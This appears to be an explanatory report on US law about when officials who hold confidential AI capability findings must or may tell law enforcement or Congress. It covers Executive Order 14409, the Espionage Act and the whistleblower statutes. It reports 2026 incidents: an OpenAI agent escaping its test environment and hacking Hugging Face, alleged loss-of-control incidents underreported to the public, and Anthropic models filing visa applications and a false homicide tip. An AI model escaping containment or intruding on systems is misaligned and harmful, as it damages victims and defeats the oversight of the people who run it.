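# Confidential government knowledge of AI capabilities: when to tell law enforcement and legislators, and when to withhold

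## What officials learn about AI systems, and what binds them to silence

Governments have begun to test artificial intelligence systems before their release. In the United States, a developer gives government testers access to an unreleased model, and the testers promise to keep what they learn about its capabilities confidential. Some of what they learn is proprietary information, meaning a company's trade secrets and commercial data, which officials may not reveal without legal authority. Some of it is classified, meaning the executive branch has formally judged that its release would harm national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it.

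A capability finding is what an official or contractor has learned, in confidence, about what an AI system can do. It may be routine (the model writes passable Portuguese) or alarming (the model can take over a power company's network without help). The law sometimes requires the holder of an alarming finding to report it and sometimes forbids them to, but in many cases it leaves the decision to them. That decision is harder when the person or body who would receive the finding may secretly be working for someone else.

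Officials can tell law enforcement, legislators or the public what they know, and these are quite different acts. Law enforcement, including FBI agents and prosecutors, can compel documents and keep a case quiet for years, but it looks for crimes and has little use for a finding that points to none. Legislators can take an interest even when there is no crime, and they can hold hearings, rewrite the law or cut a budget. They also have staff, rivals and donors. Telling the public also informs foreign intelligence services and criminals who want to know which model to steal, and it can't be undone. An argument for telling a prosecutor is therefore rarely enough to justify telling a newspaper.

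### Who comes to know, and how

The people who test AI systems are the most obvious holders of findings about what those systems can do. The Commerce Department's testing unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit is small, with a budget that the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

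Its access came through agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to supply models with limited or no guardrails, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Guardrails are the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from doing dangerous things on request. Without them, testers can see what the model is able to do, which can be much more dangerous than what customers see. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the early agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

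Intelligence staff can also learn what AI models can do by using them. Three days after signing his June 2026 order on AI security, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own professionals. It also provides for work with industry on protecting data centers and AI technology, which could include joint testing. An analyst may therefore discover a capability without running a test, by giving a model a job and seeing it do far more than anyone expected. Intelligence officers may also learn about foreign models by spying on their makers, in which case the source can be more sensitive than the information itself.

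Procurement officers see vendors' claims, negotiate prices and ask about failures. A company that joins the government's review may have to answer detailed questions about its model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break the model. An officer who has read both the vendor's answers and the testers' numbers is well placed to notice any mismatch.

Agencies without enough engineers hire contractors, whose employees may hold clearances, work beside officials and see the same information. But these employees answer to a different employer and are subject to some different laws.

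### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order that now organises much of this testing. Nearly everything in it that bears on capability findings is in section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). That section gives three officials sixty days to set up a system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. Commerce's testers had the existing agreements with the developers, but the department was a late addition even to the list of those consulted, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),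 a comparison of the signed text with a draft from May by the lobbying firm BGR.

They must first build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how good a model is at cyber operations. The tests fix a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the others, which could mean that the director sets the threshold or that the director also decides which models have crossed it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to cover the designations. Cooley also contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. There are decent reasons for keeping a cyber test secret, since publishing it would show attackers what to try and let developers train their models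 for it. But secrecy also means that a legislator without access cannot find out where the threshold is or who has crossed it.

The officials are to share the results "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the clause lists no other recipients. The order does not instruct anyone to brief a congressional committee, pass a worrying result to the Justice Department, or publish anything. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not mention developers who hide what their models can do. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing authority untouched and requires them to carry out the order consistently with applicable law, so any duties to report that existed before the order remained in force.

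The officials must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials pushed for 14. The length matters a great deal to testers, because a tester who finds something in the fourth week has very few days to check it, raise it with a superior, and decide what to do if the superior dismisses it.

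The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, along with limits on use and nondisclosure requirements, and leaves the details to the framework. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks material. The usual precautions are vetting, logging, and limits on copying. These are sensible for an unreleased model that can attack networks, but the logs can't distinguish a tester who copies a result to take it to an investigator from a thief.

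Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can withdraw. Section 5 denies that the order creates any right enforceable against the government in court, so a tester cannot sue under it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form while still building significant institutions. The government has not always kept to voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Still, as long as access depends on consent, the officials who run the programme have a motive for discretion that no statute gives them, because a developer whose secrets are disclosed at a hearing may not submit its next model.

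### The testing framework became a secret too

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework that section 3 called for around August 1 but did not publish it. According to the Axios article *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, the White House shared a draft with selected companies, which sent back edits, and then presented the final version at a meeting in early August where attendees could not scan or photograph it. The companies have since worked largely from memory. If Axios's sources are right, developers were entering an arrangement that included nondisclosure terms and whose text they could not reread. Sources also told Axios that basic matters remained unsettled, including who reviews the models and how to tell whether a model is covered, and one summed up the government's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

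In September the White House's framework for testing AI models was still confidential. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose whether they had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, chose to mention it. Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk threshold.

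Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, tried to get the text through the courts. On August 7 it filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and on September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. By its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but at the end of October the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

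The fullest description of the refusal comes from a little-known site that covers AI lawsuits, Bot Mutiny, in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It worked from the government's letter of October 30 and the attached index, which Protect Democracy had posted. The Information, which had also seen the letter, supports the main point, while the details below are as Bot Mutiny gives them. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

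- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claimed that it is classified, that another statute (the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015) forbids its release, and that it falls under the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24 is the record that the government cited on the question of legal authority. It withheld the draft under the exemption for deliberation and legal advice.
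- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. For these the government claimed classification, the 2015 statute and the exemption for confidential commercial information, because the names derive from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence.

The case for withholding looks strongest for those 28 messages, because a list of everyone who holds an unreleased model with serious hacking ability would show thieves where to find it. That reasoning applies less well to the seven pages of rules, unless the rules reveal the threshold or the tests. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were apparently clearing partners for early access about five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern it. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had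 found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### How CAISI's public reports came to an end

CAISI used to publish some of what it found. For example, it published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other large language models on nine widely used public benchmarks and one test of its own, PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

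By late June 2026 that had apparently changed. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its findings from frontier models. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) dates the reports to just after the June 2 order. The letter is evidence that the reports were circulating, but it does not prove that anyone gave the instruction. Five months later, the Associated Press stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It dated the questions from Congress to August, although Budd had raised the matter in June.

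It is harder to establish why CAISI stopped publishing. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The simplest guess is that the order classifying cyber benchmarking was the cause, but that order covers only tests of cyber capability. It gives no reason to stop publishing how a Chinese model already on the market does on public tests of mathematics or biology. The centre has gone months without a permanent director, and a lack of capacity might explain a slowdown, but it would not explain an order to stop. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the centre's findings could be muted out of deference to the industry, now that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The public evidence doesn't settle whether this has happened.

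While CAISI was publishing its findings, a congressional aide or a detective could learn at least something about frontier models by reading a web page. Now they can learn what the government has found about AI capabilities only if an official decides to release it or someone discloses it without permission.

### What the law does to someone who talks

The order sets no penalties for disclosure. A tester who discloses information can go to prison only under older laws, and there are fewer of these than people tend to assume. The United States has never had a general statute that makes it a crime to reveal classified information as such. Congress passed a bill to create one in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it.

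Prosecutors mostly rely on 18 U.S.C. 793, which descends from the Espionage Act of 1917. It protects information "relating to the national defense", a phrase the Supreme Court read broadly in *Gorin v. United States* in 1941, and does not mention classification. A person who lawfully holds such information commits a crime by wilfully passing it to someone "not entitled to receive it", if they have reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, as does losing a document through gross negligence. Courts have not accepted a good motive as a defence.

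The statute doesn't define who is entitled to receive the information, so courts have looked to the executive branch's classification rules, under which a recipient needs a clearance and a need to know. A tester could therefore face ten years in prison for describing a result to a reporter, but may be acting lawfully in describing it to an inspector general (an official inside an agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress), provided that the official has the right clearance and the tester uses the right channel.

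A narrower statute, 18 U.S.C. 798, covers classified information about codes, ciphers and communications intelligence, which is the interception of other people's messages. The prosecutor need only show that the person knowingly and wilfully gave the information to someone unauthorised, not that they had reason to expect harm. The maximum sentence is again ten years. A test result about breaking into a network is not obviously communications intelligence, but it could become so if the NSA planned to use the model to collect foreign communications, or if the model had broken a cipher. Section 798 also has an exception, which section 793 lacks, for giving information to a regularly constituted committee of Congress that has lawfully demanded it.

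Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Someone who thinks an official has done so can challenge the decision internally, but cannot safely disclose the information based on their own judgment that the classification is invalid.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, usually called the Trade Secrets Act, a federal officer or employee who reveals, without legal authority, information learned on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be removed from office. A model's architecture or training recipe fits that description. A result produced by the government's own testers is less clear-cut, though a cautious lawyer would assume that it relates to the company's "processes" or "operations". Disclosure "authorized by law"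 is not a crime, and in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court accepted that a properly made regulation can provide that authorization. The statute also covers only federal employees and a few listed groups, which do not include ordinary employees of contractors.

Contracts fill much of that gap. Anyone with access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, and may sign others with an agency or an employer. A person who breaks one can lose their clearance, and often their job as a result, and can be sued for an injunction or money. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information.

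The law makes these agreements less absolute than they tend to sound. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), an agency may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against its employees unless the agreement includes a prescribed statement that it does not override existing rights and duties concerning communications to Congress, reports of wrongdoing to an inspector general, and other whistleblower protections. That section does not cover the NSA, but Standard Form 312 includes the statement anyway. For contractors, federal procurement rules bar the government from contracting with companies whose internal agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the proper federal investigators. This rule is narrower because it does not mention Congress.

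The set statement also preserves every obligation concerning classified information. It keeps a contract from barring disclosures that another law allows, but it does not authorize any disclosures itself. The whistleblower statutes determine which disclosures are allowed. While the seven pages stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether the testing framework's own nondisclosure terms contain the statement.

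### A tester with a finding

Imagine a woman who works for a government engineering contractor, has a security clearance and has signed Standard Form 312. Her job is to run classified cyber benchmarks on a developer's unreleased model, with its guardrails off, against a copy of a network that a competent team has hardened. The model breaks in. She rebuilds the network with different defences and tries again, and the model breaks in on most attempts without human help. The developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners in sixteen days.

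Her finding is classified and relates to the national defence, so section 793 fully applies to her. Section 798 probably doesn't, unless the NSA has plans for the model that she hasn't heard about. The Trade Secrets Act may not cover her, since she is not a federal employee, but her contracts still bind her. What she should do depends on facts she can't learn from the test, and these facts differ across four versions of the case.

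In variant A, the model is very dangerous, but nobody has broken a law. The developer was candid, and her superiors have read her report. Legislators, however, may not know that such a model exists.

In variant B, the developer lied to the government. It had assured officials in writing that the model could not do this, but the files that came with the model show that its own engineers had seen the model do it in the spring.

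In variant C, the developer told the truth and the wrongdoing is within the government. Her superior removes her result from the final report because he wants the release to go ahead on schedule and hopes for a job with the developer. He tells her that the matter is classified and she has no need to discuss it further.

In variant D, she has decided to report, but the investigator or committee aide who would take her report seems oddly close to the developer. She suspects, but can't prove, that whatever she hands over will reach the developer by the evening. Variant D can occur together with any of the other variants. It is worst with C, where the person she would normally ask for advice is the one who buried the result.

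## When a finding must go to law enforcement

Whether the tester must go to the police depends more on whether somebody has committed a crime than on how dangerous the model is. Federal criminal law does not forbid a company to build a model that can break into a power company's network, or forbid anyone to test it on a copy of that network. A duty to report can arise only if someone lied about the model, stole it, exported it without a licence, or used it to enter a network without permission, and even then the duty may belong to someone other than the tester.

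### Who must report, and to whom

Four American rules cover most of the people who come across capability findings.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 U.S.C. 535(b) | Information about a federal crime involving government officers or employees | The agency's head, or the person who saw, found or received the information, "as appropriate" | The Attorney General |
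| Executive Order 12333, section 1.6(b), with the 1995 memorandum | A possible federal crime by intelligence personnel, or a listed crime by anyone else | The head of the intelligence agency, whose staff report to its general counsel or, for colleagues' crimes, its inspector general | The Attorney General |
| 5 CFR 2635.101(b)(11) | Waste, fraud, abuse or corruption | Every executive branch employee | "Appropriate authorities" |
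| FAR 52.203-13, a clause in larger federal contracts | Credible evidence of fraud, bribery, a conflict of interest, an illegal gratuity or a false claim by the contractor's own people or subcontractors, in connection with the contract | The contractor, as a company | The agency's inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer |

The U.S. Code's *Investigation of crimes involving Government officers and employees; limitations* sets a low threshold for reporting. Section 535(b) covers any "information, allegation, matter, or complaint", so nobody has to prove anything first. An older version put the duty on the agency's head alone. The current one can also reach the person who made the discovery, but "as appropriate" leaves it unclear when it does. The duty doesn't apply where another law assigns the investigation elsewhere or the Attorney General has directed otherwise, and the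 section sets no penalty for failing to report.

Intelligence agencies have a more detailed arrangement in the Department of Justice's 1995 *Memorandum of Understanding*. It cites the duty as section 1.7(a), which a 2008 amendment renumbered 1.6(b). The memorandum treats contractors and others acting for an agency as its employees. For outsiders, it lists the crimes to be reported, including unauthorised access to computers, illegal traffic in controlled technology, and crimes likely to affect national security. Such a list can leave out some crimes. In 1998 Representative Maxine Waters asked for a review to make sure that drug trafficking by anyone in the intelligence community was reported to the Justice Department, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998).

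Reports under this arrangement must protect intelligence sources and methods, and sometimes the suspect is the source. For example, an informant inside a foreign laboratory may also be smuggling American chips. In 2001, Congress required the Department of Justice to respond to such reports within a reasonable time, which is why the department has its *Guidelines Regarding Prompt Handling of Reports of Possible Criminal Activity*. Without a timely response, an intelligence agency might not know whether it could keep using the informant.

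The ethics rule for executive branch employees is the broadest and vaguest. It doesn't specify which authorities are appropriate to report to, and an employee who ignores it risks discipline rather than prosecution.

The contractor clause requires a company to report only on itself, its agents and its subcontractors. If an engineering firm testing a model discovers that the model's developer lied, the firm has no duty under the clause unless the developer is its agent or subcontractor. Submitting a model for voluntary testing doesn't make a developer subject to the clause, though the developer may hold other contracts that contain it. The wording in the contract itself is binding, and it is worth checking because the government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025.

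### Silence and concealment

Under 18 U.S.C. 4, the misprision of felony statute, a person who knows of a federal felony, "conceals" it, and does not report it as soon as possible to a judge or another federal authority can go to prison for up to three years. The statute does not create a general duty to inform, because the prosecutor has to prove concealment as well as failure to report. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court noted that courts had read the statute to require some affirmative act of concealment or participation as well as knowledge of the crime.

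A person who tells agents only part of what they know about a crime does not always commit misprision. In *United States v. Ciambrone* (1984), a man had told federal agents some of what he knew about a counterfeiting operation and wanted money for the rest. A federal appeals court reversed his misprision conviction because what he had said was true and withholding the rest was not concealment.

A tester who learns of a felony and tells no one has not committed misprision of felony. She may have if she deletes the log, rewrites the result so that nobody will notice, or misleads investigators. The crime also requires that someone actually committed a felony and that she knew it, so suspicion is not enough. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime under 18 U.S.C. 1519, with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison.

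### The crimes that AI work could involve

Four offences seem the most likely to turn up beside a capability finding:

- **False statements.** Under 18 U.S.C. 1001 it is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something material. The statement need not be one that the law required, so a developer that joins a voluntary programme and lies in its answers can still be guilty.
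- **Export violations.** A wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to twenty years. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. Whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) are controlled depends on the rules in force at the time.
- **Theft of trade secrets.** The maximum is ten years, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres.
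- **Computer intrusion.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, provided that the person did so knowingly or intentionally.

The last of these requires intent, which mattered a great deal in 2026, when the intruders were AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision).

### Who told investigators about the 2026 intrusions

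In July an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reconstructed the sequence for Reuters in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, largely from unnamed sources. The agent first tried to escape its test environment around July 9, and the intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Over the following weekend, OpenAI's staff found traces of it in their own logs. The two companies first spoke on or around July 20, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not name them.

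Hugging Face, the victim, therefore told the police before OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, knew there was anything to report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this report to law enforcement but does not give its date. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and had been transparent with them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) shows that the White House knew by July 23, when an official said that the president's technology adviser had been briefed.

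How the FBI handled the complaint is unclear. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the company might yet withdraw the complaint. By late September the bureau had announced no investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). Its director, Kash Patel, told senators that it would concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

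Lawyers disagree about whether a company can commit computer intrusion through its AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's policy, under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks that only the first company could claim surprise, because after the third or fourth incident everyone knows what the agents can do.

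Bailey probably has the stronger argument under the statute's current text. Knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that this one is inside somebody's servers now. Part of the statute punishes reckless damage, but only when it follows from intentional access, so recklessness in running a test isn't enough on its own. Kajunju's argument gets stronger the more specific the warning was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's technical account, the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

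A government tester's finding could matter to a detective even though it records no crime. Suppose testers tell a developer in March that its agent escapes a particular kind of enclosure, and in June the developer runs the agent in that same kind of enclosure, connected to the internet. The March result then shows that the company knew the agent could escape. An agency that keeps dated results and a record of whom it told is collecting such evidence without knowing it.

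State officials have had an easier time because consumer protection law does not generally require proof that anyone meant to break into a computer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within days of its disclosure, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. California's attorney general opened an inquiry and then issued a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

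California later filed a civil suit alleging that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. These figures are allegations from the complaint, reported by NBC News and relayed by the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If they are correct, investigators with subpoenas learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

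### The White House requirement of October 2026

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day it contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom President Trump had put in charge of AI policy. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from one of Anthropic's models. The company had discovered the incidents in late September, although the applications dated from May and August.

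The force responded the same day with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The statement says AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional".

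It is unclear what makes reporting compulsory, since the statement cites no statute and names no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the laboratories, but the accord they had signed at the White House ten days earlier was voluntary. A press statement can't by itself make failing to report a crime. Administration officials can still use contracts, or an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the force, to put pressure on a company that ignores them.

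It also left out the mechanics. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a way for laboratories to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

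Michael was still reporting progress on the standards on November 12. At the same meeting, officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure might report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Bloomberg's account, relayed in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says instead that agencies were urged to limit AI companies' liability for twelve months. In both accounts, officials had moved from threats towards inducements within about five weeks.

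The requirement changes little for government testers because it covers incidents and binds only companies, if it binds anyone. A model that breaks into a copied network during an authorised test has not caused an incident. Axios found that the August testing framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

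Reports that reach federal prosecutors may soon pass through one office. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. Under the memorandum behind it, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, that they are seeking to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House force. This arrangement may keep two districts from interfering with each other's investigations, but it also means that a tip to a local FBI agent may go beyond the local office.

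### How secret evidence reaches a court

Prosecutors who want to use a classified finding must persuade the agency that owns it, and then a judge, to allow its use. In *Focal Points For Initial Contacts With Intelligence Community In Criminal Cases*, a memorandum she wrote as Deputy Attorney General, Gorelick (1995) reminded federal prosecutors that they had to notify and consult the Justice Department's Criminal Division.

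In court the main law is the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congress passed it to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless the government drops the case. The Act moves the argument about secrets to a stage before the trial:

1. The judge issues an order protecting whatever classified material the defence receives, and the defence lawyers usually need security clearances.
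2. Prosecutors can ask the judge, privately, to let them withhold classified items from the defence, or to hand over a summary or an admission of the relevant facts in their place.
3. The defendant must give written notice of any classified information that they expect to reveal.
4. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General asks for one, what is relevant and admissible. The government may propose a substitute, which the judge must accept if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to make their defence.
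5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless a milder remedy would serve justice, such as dropping some of the charges or deciding a disputed fact against the government.

The Act doesn't allow prosecutors to convict a defendant with evidence kept secret from him. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the trial judge should not have let jurors see fuller versions of classified documents than the defendant had seen, but it upheld the conviction on the other evidence.

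The last step has ended prosecutions. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of obstruction and false statements in the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret sale of arms to Iran and funding of rebels in Nicaragua. He wanted to use information about CIA stations and programmes in the region in his defence. The Attorney General refused to release it, and the judge dismissed the case in 1989.

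A prosecution built on an AI capability finding could go the same way. If a developer says its model can't break into a hardened network, the prosecutor has to prove that it can. The agency might be satisfied with a one-sentence summary of the government's test, but the defence will want to know how the testers built the network, what tools they gave the model and how many attempts they counted. Those details make up the classified benchmark, so revealing them would harm the agency, while the Justice Department would get the credit for a conviction. The agency might also lose the cooperation of developers, on which the voluntary tests depend. An agency can therefore prefer no prosecution even when it isn't protecting a guilty friend, and outsiders may find it very hard to tell whether it is.

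### Venona

American codebreakers faced this choice for decades. In 1943 the US Army began work on coded Soviet cables, a project later called Venona. The cipher should have been unbreakable, but the Soviets had printed some pages of their key material twice, and the codebreakers used the repetition to read parts of about 3,000 messages. From the late 1940s they could see that people inside the Manhattan Project had passed information to Soviet intelligence.

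One of the sources was Theodore Hall, a physicist who had started work at Los Alamos at eighteen. A cable from November 1944 named him outright. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, and he admitted nothing. Prosecutors never charged him because the main evidence against him was the decrypts, which the government would not expose in court. He all but confessed in 1997, two years after the cables became public.

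In 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, advised against using the decrypts in prosecutions because the texts were fragmentary, the defence would object to them as hearsay, and a trial would expose the codebreakers' methods. The secrecy probably mattered less by then than he supposed, since Moscow had learned of the project from spies inside the American and British services.

Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, did go to trial. The Venona decrypts led the FBI to her, and agents arrested her in 1949 as she met a Soviet official. She had notes on government documents in her handbag. Two juries convicted her. In the New York case, the appeals court thought she was plainly guilty but reversed the conviction because the agents had arrested her without a warrant and the trial judge had withheld records of their wiretaps from the defence. In the Washington case, another appeals court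 sent the case back for a hearing on whether agents had listened to her calls with her lawyer. The government never retried her, and it dropped the charges in 1967. It had kept Venona out of both trials, so it could not fully explain how it had come to suspect her.

The decrypts worked better as a lead. They pointed investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, and he confessed in Britain in 1950. He was convicted on the basis of his confession, and prosecutors did not use the cables in court.

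Historians still argue about whether President Truman knew about the decrypted cables. According to an FBI memorandum from October 1949, the admiral in charge of military codebreaking wanted to tell him, an army general objected, and General Omar Bradley agreed with the objection. Bradley said he would take personal responsibility for advising the president if the contents demanded it. Officers several levels below the president thus thought the decision was theirs to make. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that Truman was never told. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who edited the official collection of documents in 1996, found no definitive evidence either way, and Jerrold and Leona Schecter claimed in 2002 that he was told as early as 1945. Truman certainly received FBI reports naming suspected spies, and he publicly dismissed some of the accusations. If nobody explained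 where the names came from, he had no good way to tell whether an accusation was based on a decrypted cable or on gossip.

### The duties in variants A and B

In variant A, where the model is dangerous but everyone has been candid, none of the four rules applies, because the tester has no evidence of a crime, fraud or abuse. She would take a legal risk for no benefit if she gave a classified result to an FBI agent who has no need to know it. The answer would change if the model had escaped from the copied network and entered a real one. The intrusion might not be a crime, for lack of intent, but investigators would have to decide that, and the network's owner would need to know at once.

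In variant B, the developer gave a written assurance that its own engineers' files contradict, which looks like a false statement under section 1001. But the tester may have no personal duty to report it. Section 535(b) concerns crimes involving government personnel, and the suspect here is a company. The ethics rule binds the federal employees she works with but not her. The clause in her employer's contract covers only the employer's own people and subcontractors.

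Whether she must report then depends largely on who is running the test. If it is the NSA, the 1995 memorandum treats her as an employee, and she must report listed crimes by outsiders to the general counsel. The list does not name false statements, but a lie about a model that can take down networks could well be a crime "likely to affect the national security", so she should let the lawyers decide. If CAISSI is running the test, reporting the same lie may be optional, because the memorandum does not apply to the Commerce Department's testers, who are not an intelligence agency.

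She should report it in either case. An inspector general who is cleared to receive the finding can take it to the Justice Department. She should preserve the files as they arrived, note when she read them, and describe the mismatch without embellishment. She should not try to prove the crime herself. The person who signed the assurance may not have known what the engineers saw, or the engineers may have given the model tools that the government did not ask about, and either fact could cause a prosecution to fail.

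The files also make variant B easier to prosecute than Hall's case was. They belong to the developer and may not be classified, so a grand jury could subpoena the originals. Prosecutors could then use the company's own records to prove what it knew in the spring, perhaps without showing a jury the government's benchmark.

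## What legislators are entitled to know

In variant A, where the model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law, the police can do little. Congress could change the law, pay for better defences or question the developer, but only if somebody tells it that the model exists.

American law requires certain agencies to keep certain congressional committees informed, and it separately protects some employees who approach Congress on their own. An agency's duty to report falls on the people who run it. If the director of the NSA owes the intelligence committees a report and never sends it, an employee who tests AI models there has broken no law, but the director's failure doesn't authorise her to send the report herself. An employee may also have a lawful way to tell Congress something that her agency had no duty to report.

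### The duty to keep two committees informed

The main duty to inform legislators is in the National Security Act. Under its *General congressional oversight provisions*, 50 U.S.C. 3091, the President must ensure that the House and Senate intelligence committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and are told promptly of any illegal intelligence activity. The section allows an activity to begin without the committees' approval.

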